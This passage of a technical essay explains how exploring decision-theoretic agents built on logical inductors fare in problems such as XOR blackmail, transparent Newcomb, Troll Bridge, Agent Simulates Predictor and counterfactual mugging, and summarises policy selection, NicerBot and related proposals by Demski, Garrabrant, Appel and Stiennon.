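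Suppose the disaster happens only once in a million rounds, and the agent would pay in at least 1 per cent of rounds. Over a million rounds, it would pay about 10,000 times or more, and at most about one letter would come with a disaster. Since the agent would pay after almost every letter, the market's probability of payment would rise above 99 per cent. The rule would then make the agent refuse. The blackmailer would foresee this and send nothing unless there was a disaster, so the agent can't keep paying in 1 per cent of rounds.

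If behaviour settles, the agent ends up paying in response to 99 of every 100 letters it receives, which keeps the probability at the threshold. With one disaster per million rounds, the agent pays about 99 times per million rounds. In nearly all the other rounds, the blackmailer works out that the agent would refuse and leaves it alone. The table applies the same calculation to more frequent disasters.

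| Chance of disaster | Rounds in which the agent would pay | Average loss | Average loss if it always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.515 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.092 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |

The protection therefore works only when the disaster is very rare. An agent with this threshold refuses in more than 99 per cent of rounds only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 10,000. An agent that explored by tossing a coin would have no such protection. If the coin forced it to refuse 1 per cent of the time, it would pay in the other 99 per cent and lose about 0.99 per round, however rare the disaster was.

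The agent still estimates that paying is better than refusing. It refuses only because it is too confident that it will pay, and that confidence is wrong in almost every round.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the same rule does lasting damage. One box always holds 1, and the other holds either 10 or nothing. The agent can see inside both before choosing. The predictor puts 10 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing the 10. So whenever the agent sees the 10, it takes only that box.

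If the agent saw a full box infinitely often, the market would learn that it one-boxes in that case, with a probability tending to 1. Once that probability was high enough, the exploration rule would make the agent take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty. The agent can therefore see a full box only finitely many times, and after that the box is always empty. In each later round, the predictor finds that the exploration rule would make the agent take both boxes if the box were full.

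In the blackmail problem, an agent that is about to refuse occasionally receives a letter because of a disaster, and those refusals keep the market's probability of payment down to 99 per cent. In transparent Newcomb, however, an agent that is about to take both boxes never sees a full box. The agent therefore never sees a counterexample to its excessive confidence, and because of that confidence it loses the 10 in every round.

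Demski thinks that other ways of exploring do only a little better against perfect predictors. An agent that tossed a coin would not get stuck in this way, because the toss would sometimes lead it to take a different action. But whenever the toss led it to take both boxes, the predictor would have left one empty, so the agent would never learn what happens when it takes both while the 10 is inside.

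### Trials that the agent never gets to carry out

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how this affects an agent that is trying to learn. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and will take it to town only if he foresees that it will pay him there. In the original story, the agent dies if left behind. In a repeatable version, it instead loses 1,000 if left behind and 100 if it pays the driver.

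Suppose the agent has always paid, and its exploration rule now requires it to refuse the next time it is in town. The driver foresees the refusal and leaves the agent in the desert. Because the agent has not reached town, the refusal is still due, and the same thing happens in the next round. From then on, the agent loses 1,000 per round because of a refusal it never carries out. This problem is called stuck exploration. The agent in transparent Newcomb has a similar problem, since it can take the action its rule requires only if the box is full.

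Tying each trial to a particular round gets the agent out of the desert. If the rule requires a refusal in round 500, the requirement lapses in round 501 whether or not the agent reached town. With a 1 per cent chance of a required refusal in each round, the driver leaves the agent behind about once in 100 rounds, and the agent loses an average of 10 per round.

But the agent still doesn't learn what happens when it refuses. After 10,000 rounds, it has been to town about 9,900 times and paid every time. In the other 100 or so rounds, the rule required it to refuse, and it stayed in the desert. It has never refused in town, so its conditional expectation for refusing, given that it has arrived, is still based on no cases. Forced trials guarantee results for every action only if requiring an action can't prevent the situation in which the agent would try it.

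In the record, the agent is never in town in the rounds for which the rule has scheduled a refusal. An evidential agent could infer from this that someone is probably predicting it. AIXI is outside its environment, so it couldn't infer this directly. It would notice something odd, and might explain it with a connection that doesn't exist.

The agent could also commit to a randomly chosen response before the round begins and record that commitment along with the result. Rounds would cost 100 when it had committed to paying and 1,000 when it had committed to refusing. It could then learn to pay without ever refusing in town. The agent would be testing a policy, and its measurements would include the effect of the driver's ability to foresee the trial.

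### A troll that destroys the bridge

In Troll Bridge, the outcome depends on why the agent acts, whereas the blackmailer, the predictor and the driver respond only to what it will do. The forum post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) describes a version for exploring agents and credits the main ideas to Eisenstat. An agent can stay put and get 5, or cross a bridge. If it crosses by choice, it gets 10. If its exploration rule forces it to cross, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0.

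Suppose exploration with a total ε of 0.02 forces about 100 crossings and 100 stays in 10,000 rounds. The table compares two agents that learn from conditional expectations, as LIEDT does, and differ only in their initial expectations.

| | Expects the bridge to collapse | Expects the bridge to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings by choice | 0 | 9,800 |
| Forced crossings, all of which end in destruction | 100 | 100 |
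| Average result of crossing | 0 | 9.90 |
| Average result of staying | 5 | 5 |
| Average utility per round | 4.95 | 9.85 |

The agent in the left-hand column could double its earnings by crossing deliberately, but it never does, because every crossing it has made while exploring has ended in destruction. Those crossings appear to confirm its false belief that crossing deliberately would yield 0.

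The better-informed traders gained money from forced trials of the ten, but they lose money from forced crossings of the bridge. Traders who bet that crossing yields nothing win whenever a forced crossing settles their contracts. Traders who know that a deliberate crossing would be safe lose if they bet on crossing, because the agent never crosses deliberately. If the better-informed traders again risked 1 per cent of their money per round, they would lose about half of it over 68 forced crossings, the same number of trials it took to correct the price of the ten.

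More exploration would only add to the misleading evidence. The agent needs to know what happens when it crosses while not exploring, and it cannot learn this from exploration rounds. Even if it estimated that value separately, it would have no cases to base the estimate on. A simple average over all its crossings would favour crossing only if more than half of them were deliberate. The agent has no reason to make even one deliberate crossing, and after 100 forced crossings it would need more than 100.

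LICDT does even worse than LIEDT, which could at least keep crossing if it started out crossing. LICDT considers only exploration rounds, so whatever its initial beliefs, it compares 0 for crossing with 5 for staying. Once the market has learned these values, LICDT stays on its side of the bridge.

The post by abramdemski also sketches an argument that even an agent that has been crossing successfully will eventually stop. If the agent found a proof that crossing yields 0, it would cross only when exploring, and the troll would then destroy the bridge. A proof that crossing yields 0 would therefore make the claim true. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing yields 0, however many times it has crossed safely. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that he did not believe the argument.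 He wanted more care over Löb's theorem and over steps that hold only for "sufficiently large" n, and suggested looking at a market in which a trader with 90 per cent of the initial money wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that such a trader would lose everything immediately if the market became certain of a claim as soon as a proof appeared. He granted that a market that moved towards certainty quickly but not immediately might block the argument, and that someone should check the argument more thoroughly.

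### Whether the problem is unfair

In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel opposes forced exploration because of traps but doesn't think Troll Bridge is a good argument against it. He points out that one could design a similar troll for almost any agent that explores, as long as the troll can recognise when the agent is crossing in order to learn.

If an algorithm sometimes acts at random, the troll can destroy the bridge at those times. Other algorithms add a bonus to an action's expected reward for the information gained by trying it, and the troll can destroy the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing exceeds some level. Appel also considers an algorithm that overestimates untried actions and returns to neglected ones at a roughly logarithmic rate. If its initial estimate for crossing is low enough, a troll that destroys the bridge on those returns can keep it from ever learning to cross. He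 suspects that people might fail too, if the troll destroyed the bridge whenever someone felt like doing something unusual to see what would happen.

Appel calls the problem unfair mainly because the troll stops randomised experiments from working, by making the result depend on whether the agent is running one. Appel argues that if good performance requires a particular assumption, we shouldn't demand optimal behaviour in an environment built to violate it.

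Appel at first thought Thompson sampling might be an exception. A commenter objected that drawing a hypothesis at random is still randomisation, so a troll could target it. Appel replied that Troll Bridge depends on two separate reasons for crossing: the agent thinks crossing is best, or an exploration step forces it to cross. Thompson sampling uses the same procedure in every round, so it has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect. But he agreed that the troll could instead destroy the bridge whenever the agent crossed despite ranking another action higher.

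Suppose an agent using Thompson sampling considers only two hypotheses, that the bridge always holds and that it always collapses, and gives a 20 per cent probability to the bridge holding. Its expected utility for crossing is 2, so it prefers staying. About one round in five, it draws the hypothesis that the bridge holds and crosses. The troll destroys the bridge, the agent becomes certain that the bridge always collapses, and it never crosses again. If it had started at 60 per cent, its expected utility for crossing would have been 6, and its first crossing would have succeeded and made it certain that the bridge was safe. Thompson sampling therefore produces the same two outcomes as forced exploration, and the agent's initial beliefs determine which one occurs.

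Demski came to agree that a troll who punishes only exploration is unfair. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes two tests for a more serious version of the problem. The first is that the agent must fail whatever it believes at the start. The exploration version doesn't pass this test, because an agent that is optimistic enough crosses safely and keeps crossing. A stricter troll could also destroy the bridge under any agent without a record of successful crossings. No agent could then build up such a record, so every agent would fail.

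But the stricter troll fails the second test, which is whether the agent still seems to have a way out that it doesn't take, because an agent facing this troll could do nothing differently. *Troll Bridge*, a longer account of Eisenstat's results, compares the situation to that of an agent that gets burned every time it puts its hand in a fire and is right to stop.

The argument from Löb's theorem, if sound, is more serious. *Troll Bridge* describes an exploring logical-inductor agent that crosses for a long time and reliably receives 10, then finds the proof and stops. The post omits the proof for this case but gives one for an idealised agent that is certain of everything its logic can prove. In that version, the troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because it had given crossing a probability of zero. The agent is certain that crossing would lead to the bridge's destruction,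 so it refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 from the destruction and gain 10 from a safe crossing.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to weaken the link between proof and belief. If a market limits how many bets its traders can make, a proof may not change the market's beliefs immediately. A proof that crossing is bad then doesn't guarantee that the agent won't cross, and the agent can keep crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* regards this approach as interesting but unprincipled, because making the market respond better to proofs would improve its beliefs but worsen the agent's decisions.

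If we accept that the exploration version is unfair, an agent's failure at the bridge is no reason to abandon exploration. But any guarantee for an exploring agent then covers only environments that meet a fairness condition like Demski's, and the agent may be unable to tell whether its environment does. For example, an agent that has crossed only when exploration forced it to, and has 100 failures on record, would have the same record if the bridge collapsed under everyone.

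The unfairness objection also doesn't apply to the earlier problems in this section. Once the blackmailer's letter has arrived, the agent loses 1 by paying and 2 by refusing, whether it acts by choice or because of a rule. The trials still lead LICDT to pay. A condition that only compares forced with chosen actions would miss this, because the harm comes from the blackmailer's control over which responses the agent observes.

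An agent could perhaps recognise Troll Bridge and decide not to explore there. In a comment on Appel's post, Demski thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could generally rely on the chicken rule but choose not to use it in cases like this. Switching off exploration would raise the optimistic agent's average from 9.85 to 10, but the pessimistic agent's only from 4.95 to 5, because the pessimistic agent would still believe crossing was bad and would have even less reason to cross.

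*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests instead that the agent estimate an action's value without computing it from the conditional expectation. The two should agree in situations that actually occur, but they could differ inside a hypothetical argument such as the one based on Löb's theorem. A proof that crossing is bad would then not automatically make the agent refuse to cross, which would block the argument. Demski had not yet constructed an agent of this kind. In a discussion of *Troll Bridge*, he suggested that such an agent could become confident in its estimate by crossing similar bridges many times. For that, the pessimistic agent would need some bridges that it was willing to cross by choice.

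## Exploring predictably, and exploring over policies

LIEDT learns to take both boxes because a predictor that knows only what the agent knows can't predict when the agent will explore. Demski's 2017 forum post *Predictable Exploration* suggests a direct remedy, which is for the agent to keep trying actions it wouldn't otherwise choose, but in a way that others can foresee. The predictor would then fill the opaque box before the agent tries one-boxing and leave it empty before the agent tries two-boxing, so the agent would learn the payoff of each action when others expect it.

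The obvious way to do this is to explore on an easily predicted schedule, for example by forcing the agent to take one box in round 100 and both boxes in round 200. But the agent's own market can predict the schedule too. In round 100 it predicts with certainty that the agent will take one box, so the conditional expectation for taking both is undefined or unreliable. In rounds without a forced action, the conditional expectation for whichever action the agent doesn't choose has the same problem. A rich trader can keep the price wrong in those rounds, just as it could when the agent tried the ten only on every hundredth day.

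A schedule also lets opponents exploit the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate can defect, which leaves the agent with 0. If the opponent foresees defection and defects too, the agent gets 1. The agent would learn from these trials to defect.

Demski added in a comment that foreseeable trials of single actions don't help an agent find the right mixture when it ought to randomise. In Death in Damascus, for example, foreseeable trials of staying and of fleeing both end in death, so the agent wouldn't learn from them that it could survive half the time by tossing a coin.

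### NicerBot

Demski responds to exploitation by having the agent try policies instead of actions. A policy could depend on everything the agent has computed, which gives far too many policies for a logical inductor to evaluate. In a game where both players move at once, a much smaller class may be enough, in which each policy sets the agent's probability of cooperating based on its estimate of how likely its partner is to cooperate.

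*Predictable Exploration* uses a policy of this kind called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it expects from its partner. Let c be the partner's probability of cooperating and r NicerBot's. With the payoffs used so far, the partner's expected payoff is

1 + 2r − c.

If r were fixed, the partner would do best by always defecting. But if NicerBot predicts c correctly and adds 0.01, r equals c + 0.01, up to a maximum of 1. Until r reaches that maximum, the partner's payoff is 1.02 + c, so the partner gains by cooperating more.

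When two NicerBots meet, each tries to cooperate slightly more than the other, so they can settle only where both always cooperate. Without that margin, each would match the other's expected probability of cooperating, and they could stay at any level of cooperation, including permanent defection.

Suppose exploration occasionally makes the agent follow NicerBot, and a partner who can foresee this cooperates in response. The agent then gets about 2 in those rounds instead of the 1 from mutual defection, so it learns that NicerBot does well and starts to choose it deliberately.

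The table shows what happens with three kinds of partner. LIEDT explores with a total ε of 0.02.

| NicerBot's partner | Partner cooperates | NicerBot cooperates | Partner's payoff | NicerBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another NicerBot | 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A partner that makes the best reply | 99% | 100% | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| LIEDT | 1% | 2% | 1.03 | 1.00 |

The second row shows why two NicerBots are not in equilibrium. NicerBot cooperates with certainty once its partner cooperates 99 per cent of the time, so the partner gains nothing by cooperating more often than that. Each player would therefore do slightly better by cooperating a little less than NicerBot does. Demski thought it plausible that behaviour would hover around NicerBot's anyway.

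LIEDT and LICDT defect against NicerBot because NicerBot, like the imitator described earlier, can't predict their forced trials. NicerBot loses very little to such a partner, whereas an agent that always cooperated would get only 0.02 per round.

A shrewder partner could exploit the way the agent learns by defecting whenever exploration selects NicerBot and cooperating only with a more generous policy, which Demski calls NicerBot++. If NicerBot++ adds a margin of 0.4, the partner can cooperate 60 per cent of the time and the agent will still always cooperate. The partner then gets 2.4 and the agent 1.2. The agent gets only 0.99 from NicerBot when the partner defects, so it learns to prefer NicerBot++. The partner gives up 0.99 in each trial of NicerBot, but afterwards gains 0.39 per round compared with its best reply to NicerBot.

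A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* reached a similar idea by asking which connections an agent should want between its action and other people's predictions. The chicken rule and ordinary exploration disrupt all predictions of the agent, so they also remove useful connections, such as the one between the agent's cooperation and a partner's prediction of it. The commenter proposed that the agent choose its policy predictably, but that the policy could make its actions easy or hard to predict. Predictable actions help in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas an agent trying to evade Death needs to act unpredictably.

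### Choosing with an earlier market state

An agent that foresees its own trials loses its estimates for everything else, and trying policies doesn't by itself solve this problem. Demski solves it by having the agent choose with an earlier market state. For example, the agent's trials could depend on a sentence that refers to that sentence's own price after 20 steps. The market can't predict the trials at step 20, so each option has a positive probability and its conditional expectation is defined. Anyone who can run the market much further can work out the price and foresee the trial.

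On its own, this just means running the market for less time, which makes the agent easier to predict but also less intelligent. Demski therefore has the early market state choose only a policy, and lets the policy consult a much later state before it selects an action. The 2017 post by abramdemski turns this into an algorithm called policy selection. In round n, the agent takes four steps:

1. Run the logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is far smaller than n, for example log n.
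2. Use P_f(n) to estimate the expected utility of following each policy in a finite set.
3. If a self-referential sentence calls for exploration, pick a policy pseudorandomly. Otherwise, pick the policy with the highest estimate. The sentences that control exploration work like S_n but refer to prices in P_f(n).
4. Run the inductor on to P_n, give P_n to the chosen policy, and take the action it outputs.

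A policy here is any program that takes P_n as input and outputs an action. Examples include "take one box", NicerBot, and LIEDT's rule of taking the action with the highest conditional expectation under P_n. The agent can therefore still use everything in P_n if the early state picks a policy that relies on it. In most of the problems Demski considers, the policy does little computation itself and relies mostly on P_n.

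The early state can't say much about any particular round. If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down, every round from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151 has an f(n) of 20. After 20 steps, the market may not yet trade sentences that mention numbers as long as these. Step 2 therefore estimates

E_m[U(x) | f(x)=m and the agent follows policy p in round x],

where m is f(n) and x is an unspecified round. The policy can take account of the actual round later, when it reads P_n. For these estimates to become reliable, Demski assumes a market that withstands traders with exponential computing time, not just polynomial time.

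The set of policies must grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but slowly. Suppose it contains 1,000 policies worth 5 each, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 8.2. If the set also contains a policy worth 7, one of the worse policies will usually have a higher estimate by chance. The estimate for any one policy may improve over time, but if new policies are added too quickly, most of the set will always have bad estimates.

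The market can correct this bias if its traders have time to examine the set. Suppose the market overestimates the chosen policy by δ on average. A trader can't reliably identify the chosen policy, because it must respond continuously to prices. But it can bet against every policy whose estimate is within ε of the highest, for some ε smaller than δ. Demski thought it quite likely that some rate of growth would leave traders enough time to do this, but did not work one out.

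### Agent Simulates Predictor

Policy selection does best in problems where others can predict the agent even though it has more computing power than they do. The standard example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in 2010. The predictor understands the agent well enough to predict its choice, and the agent can simulate the predictor to work out what is in the opaque box.

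In a version for logical inductors, the agent computes P_n and the predictor has time only to compute P_g(n), where g(n) is smaller than n. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the agent's utility in dollars is

U_n = 1,000,000·P_g(n)(A_n=one-box) + 1,000·1(A_n=two-box).

LIEDT can look up the first term before it acts, so it takes both boxes, and the opaque box ends up nearly empty. It also took both boxes when the predictor consulted the agent's own market.

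The result of policy selection depends on whether the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent has chosen. The table assumes that the agent considers only two policies, always taking one box and always taking both, and that exploration forces each policy in 1 per cent of rounds. The figures are for an agent and a predictor that have finished learning.

| | f(n) far below g(n) | f(n) above g(n) |
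|---|---|---|
| Does the predictor foresee the trials? | Yes | No |
| Result when a trial forces one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Result when a trial forces two-boxing | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Policy the agent settles on | One box | Both boxes |
| Average per round | $990,010 | $10,990 |

In the left-hand column, the contents of the box are not yet settled in P_f(n). Under P_f(n), they depend on the chosen policy, and the trials confirm this because the predictor foresees them. In the right-hand column, the prediction is already settled in P_f(n) and the predictor can't foresee the trials, so the agent behaves like LIEDT.

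If the predictor instead fills the box completely whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident of one-boxing, the agent can do slightly better with a policy of taking one box just over 95 per cent of the time, with exceptions the predictor can't foresee. It always finds a full box and gains almost 50 dollars per round on average from the transparent one.

The same method lets the agent refuse to pay in XOR blackmail, because the agent compares rules for answering letters before it knows whether one has arrived. The blackmailer examines a simulated copy of the agent that has received a letter, so a trial of each rule also covers the rounds without a letter.

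Demski also describes a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers planting them to never existing. Policy selection leads it to plant them, as long as its existence is still uncertain in the early state. If the agent can infer from its axioms or sense-data at the outset that it exists, its existence no longer appears to depend on its policy, and this solution becomes much harder to get.

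Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it works only with a suitable f, which also determines how the agent behaves when a bet depends on a logical coin. The method also doesn't solve Troll Bridge.

### Why a shorter proof search is not a substitute

An agent that reasons by proof also has trouble with Agent Simulates Predictor, and it might seem that such an agent could also choose a policy after a short search. The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* presents Vladimir Slepnev's formal version of the problem. The predictor uses the standard axioms of set theory but considers only proofs up to a certain length. The agent uses the weaker axioms of arithmetic, with no limit on proof length. It looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and acts on the first proof it finds.

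The agent has enough time to work out what the predictor does. If the box is full, it can prove that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000 dollars, so it takes both. If the box is empty, it can prove that taking both yields 1,000 dollars and can't prove that any action yields more, so it again takes both. The predictor proves all this in advance and leaves the box empty.

The agent succeeds if it and the predictor swap axioms and time limits. It can then prove that whatever the predictor proves is true, and that the predictor will prove whatever the agent does. It therefore finds a proof that taking one box yields a million dollars, and takes one box. A commenter noted that the unsuccessful agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right for it. The commenter still found it worrying that this agent can prove that one-boxing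 yields nothing but can't prove that it yields a million.

In a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considered what would happen if the unsuccessful agent stopped searching well before the predictor did. It could then reason that if it took one box, the predictor would find a short proof of this, so the agent would get the million. It wouldn't need to trust the predictor's axioms. But an agent that always stopped early would do badly on problems that reward longer thought, so it would need a way to decide when to stop.

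To make that decision, the agent would have to prove that it is still early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does. It would also have to check that the predictor won't prove anything false in the time the predictor has, which takes a longer search. Demski thought it very unlikely that any one length of search would allow both, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

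A logical inductor doesn't need a proof that the predictor is reliable. Within limits, it can learn to trust a stronger system's conclusions even if it can't prove that system consistent. Demski therefore expected some stage to be early enough for the predictor to foresee the agent's choice, but late enough for the market to trust the predictor.

### Using what the later market knows

Policy selection doesn't need P_n to estimate what an untaken action would bring, because the agent has already chosen using P_f(n). An agent may still want to compare actions using all the information in P_n. Nisan Stiennon objected in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) that early exploration doesn't make this possible. The later market, P_n, can compute whether the agent explored at the early stage, so it can rule out the actions the agent won't take, and the expectations conditional on those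 actions are again undefined.

Stiennon's test environment reproduces this difficulty without a logical inductor. The agent receives a prior, which represents the early market state, and an observation, which represents what the market learns later and may reveal whether the agent is about to explore.

The prior must correctly describe how the agent behaves, but the agent's behaviour depends on the prior. Stiennon uses a fixed-point theorem to find priors that meet this requirement. An agent does well if, for every such prior, it gets high utility and accurately predicts the result of the action it actually takes.

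Suppose the agent can take the five-dollar bill or a ticket that pays 20 dollars or nothing with equal probability. Before choosing, it observes what the ticket pays and whether it is exploring. An agent that ignores the observation can condition on both actions. It values the ticket at 10 dollars, takes it unless it is exploring, and earns about 10 dollars on average. An agent that took the ticket only when it paid 20 would earn about 12.50. But if such an agent updates on "the ticket pays nothing, and this isn't an exploration round", it becomes certain that it will take the five. Taking the ticket then has probability zero, so the expected payoff conditional on taking it is undefined.

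The agent needs the information about the ticket without the information about exploration. Stiennon had tried to separate the two earlier that year in *logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*. Differential privacy methods release useful statistics from a database while revealing very little about any one person in it. Here, the agent takes as much information as it can from the later market without learning which action the early market's trial selected.

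Stiennon starts with an agent that decides at an early stage k whether to explore. If P_n gives an action a probability below some small threshold, the agent uses P_k's estimate for that action in exploration rounds. This is enough for the agent to one-box in Agent Simulates Predictor, even if the predictor runs to stage n−1. P_k assigns high probability to the predictor foreseeing a trial of two-boxing, so its estimate is about 1,000 dollars for two-boxing and about a million for one-boxing.

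The early estimate fails if the later market has relevant information that the earlier one lacked. Suppose taking both boxes also pays a bonus of a million dollars whenever a sentence X is true. X is true exactly when P_(n−1) gives it a probability below one half, so the agent can tell whether X is true but the predictor can't. If the agent takes both boxes only when X is true, the predictor gives one-boxing a probability of one half and puts 500,000 dollars in the opaque box.

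When X is false, P_n's estimate for one-boxing is 500,000 dollars. Its estimate for two-boxing would have to come from P_k, which doesn't determine whether X is true. A one-half chance of a million-dollar bonus plus the 1,000 dollars in the transparent box comes to 501,000 dollars. The agent would therefore take both boxes, which contradicts the assumption that it one-boxes when X is false.

Stiennon's proposal keeps the early market's conditional estimates but weights them by the later market's beliefs about some variable Y:

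P_n(φ | ψ) := Σ_y P_k(φ | ψ and Y=y)·P_n(Y=y)

Here ψ might be "the agent takes both boxes" and φ might be a statement about its utility. Both probabilities also condition on exploration. Y must be independent of the agent's action under P_k, so that learning Y gives no information about which action the trial selected. In the example, Y can be X.

| | Estimate for one box | Estimate for both boxes |
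|---|---|---|
| X false, using P_k alone for two-boxing | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| X false, using what P_n knows about X | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| X true, using what P_n knows about X | $1,000,000 | $1,501,000 |

With this correction, the agent takes both boxes only when X is true, as assumed. It averages $1,000,500 per round, slightly more than the $1,000,000 it would get by always taking one box.

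If X is related to the action, the agent can't use it directly, so Stiennon gives a procedure for building a suitable Y from X, the action and extra randomness. Stiennon also stated a theorem for a broad class of problems with predictors. It was supposed to show that for each such problem, there is a logical inductor, an early stage k and a variable Y with which the agent does at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action, apart from an error that tends to zero. In the proof sketch, a trader that bets on the agent taking the best constant action has a large budget, so the theorem wouldn't cover every logical inductor.

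Stiennon later added a note that the post has major flaws. The procedure makes Y as informative as possible about X to someone who knows the action, whereas the theorem and examples require Y to be informative to someone who doesn't. A variable can satisfy one requirement without the other. For example, if X usually matches the action, Y could record whether they match. Someone who knows the action could then work out X exactly from Y, but someone who doesn't may learn little about X.

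The method also depends heavily on which facts go into X, and Stiennon conceded that just including enough of them doesn't solve the problem. Someone has to supply a good value of k, too. Stiennon hoped that traders in the market could eventually work out Y for themselves, and that the method could be extended from choosing actions to choosing policies.

### When both players try to choose first

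In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent fixes a policy and the predictor responds. If both players can choose early, each may expect the other to respond. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes this failure in asymptotic decision theory (ADT), an earlier proposal that also solves Agent Simulates Predictor. An ADT agent evaluates a strategy by replacing itself with that strategy in a description of the problem.

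The failure occurs in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. The agent calculates that an opponent facing a driver who always goes straight would learn to swerve, so it goes straight. If the opponent is the same kind of agent, it makes the same calculation, and they crash.

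Demski presented policy selection as a way to keep the success of asymptotic decision theory while doing less badly in games. A policy can depend on any sentence in the market, so two drivers could use a distant digit of π to decide who swerves. Demski expected the results to resemble correlated equilibria, where players coordinate using shared or related signals. How the agents would come to use the same signal remained open, and Demski expected the outcome to change considerably if the agents used different functions f.

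In a 2019 follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski was more pessimistic. An agent benefits from fixing its policy before others choose, because they then have to respond to it. But if two agents both try this, each must choose an entire policy, which is harder than choosing an action, with less time and worse information about the other. Their early choices resemble those of two people who decide without seeing each other's decisions.

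Agents can learn what to expect from each other by playing repeatedly, but repetition allows very many stable outcomes, some of them bad for everyone. Trying out policies doesn't solve this problem, because a partner can choose which policies to reward. For example, when the partner holds out for NicerBot++, the agent that learns from its trials accepts 1.2 per round, although mutual cooperation would have given it 2.

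## Exploration and updateless choice

Policy selection lets an agent choose before a predictor makes its prediction. In some problems, the agent must also choose before it learns a certain fact, because afterwards it cannot find out by trial how much the better choice is worth.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor makes the agent an offer that depends on a coin flip. If the coin lands one way, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the first result. In the logical version, the coin is replaced by a distant digit of π that neither side has computed when the predictor makes the offer. The agent then computes the digit, finds that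 it has lost, and must decide whether to pay.

Before the agent computes the digit, a policy of paying is worth

½×(−100) + ½×10,000 = 4,950 dollars,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Afterwards, paying costs 100 dollars and refusing costs nothing. An agent that makes an updateless choice pays, because it keeps to the policy that was best by its earlier beliefs.

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent game about keeping secrets. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it, but loses 25 cents by hiding it if Bob then thinks high and low are equally likely. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Always showing low cards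 therefore costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for hiding every card. Garrabrant compares this kind of problem to poker, and to people who keep up plausible deniability even when they have no secret to protect.

Whether the agent should pay is disputed. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni considers the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and argues that the updateless policy earns the most only according to a prior the agent no longer holds, so that policy's earlier advantage gives the agent no reason to follow it now. But DiGiovanni accepts that an agent might reasonably make itself updateless beforehand. That is enough to raise the question of how an agent that learns by exploring could find out which policy it would have wanted.

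### What trials teach an agent that knows the digit

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 of these offers, each with a different digit, and explores with a total ε of 0.02 after computing the digit. It loses about 5,000 times. In those rounds, exploration forces about 50 payments of 100 dollars each and about 50 refusals, which cost nothing, so the agent learns to refuse.

In the other 5,000 rounds, the agent has nothing to decide. If the predictor can work out when the exploration rule would have forced a payment, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars in about 50 of them. The agent paid nothing in those rounds, so none of this money counts towards its estimate for paying. The table shows what happens if the rule forces payments more often and the agent otherwise refuses.

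| Share of losing rounds with a forced payment | Agent's average per round | Average recorded for paying | Average recorded for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $49.50 | −$100 | $0 |
| 10% | $495 | −$100 | $0 |
| 50% | $2,475 | −$100 | $0 |

More exploration makes the agent richer but doesn't change either estimate, because both are correct for an agent that has already lost. An agent that chose to pay, but was forced to refuse 1 per cent of the time, would average 4,900.50 dollars.

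### Garrabrant's hidden bit

LIEDT took both boxes in Newcomb's problem because the predictor couldn't foresee its forced trials. Garrabrant constructed a version of counterfactual mugging that removes this difficulty, and the agent still fails. It chooses between the two bills, and its utility is

U_n = A_n + 100·b_n·Q_n(A_n=5 | b_n=0)^1000.

Here A_n is the value of the bill the agent takes, and b_n is a random bit that the agent knows but the predictor learns only much later. Q_n is the market state of the predictor, which is a much more powerful logical inductor than the agent's. Garrabrant also assumes that the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if given a false value for the bit.

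When b_n is 1, the agent therefore gets a bonus if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five had b_n been 0. The exponent makes the bonus almost all-or-nothing. The bonus is 100 if the predictor is certain, about 37 if the predictor is 99.9 per cent sure, and close to zero at 99 per cent. The table shows the four possible policies when the agent doesn't explore and the predictor is certain of what the agent would do.

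| Policy | Utility when the bit is 0 | Utility when the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the five | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the five on 0 and the ten on 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take the ten on 0 and the five on 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

If the agent didn't know the bit, ordinary exploration would be enough for it to learn to take the five. The predictor would foresee each forced trial, so trials of the five would yield 55 on average and trials of the ten would yield 10.

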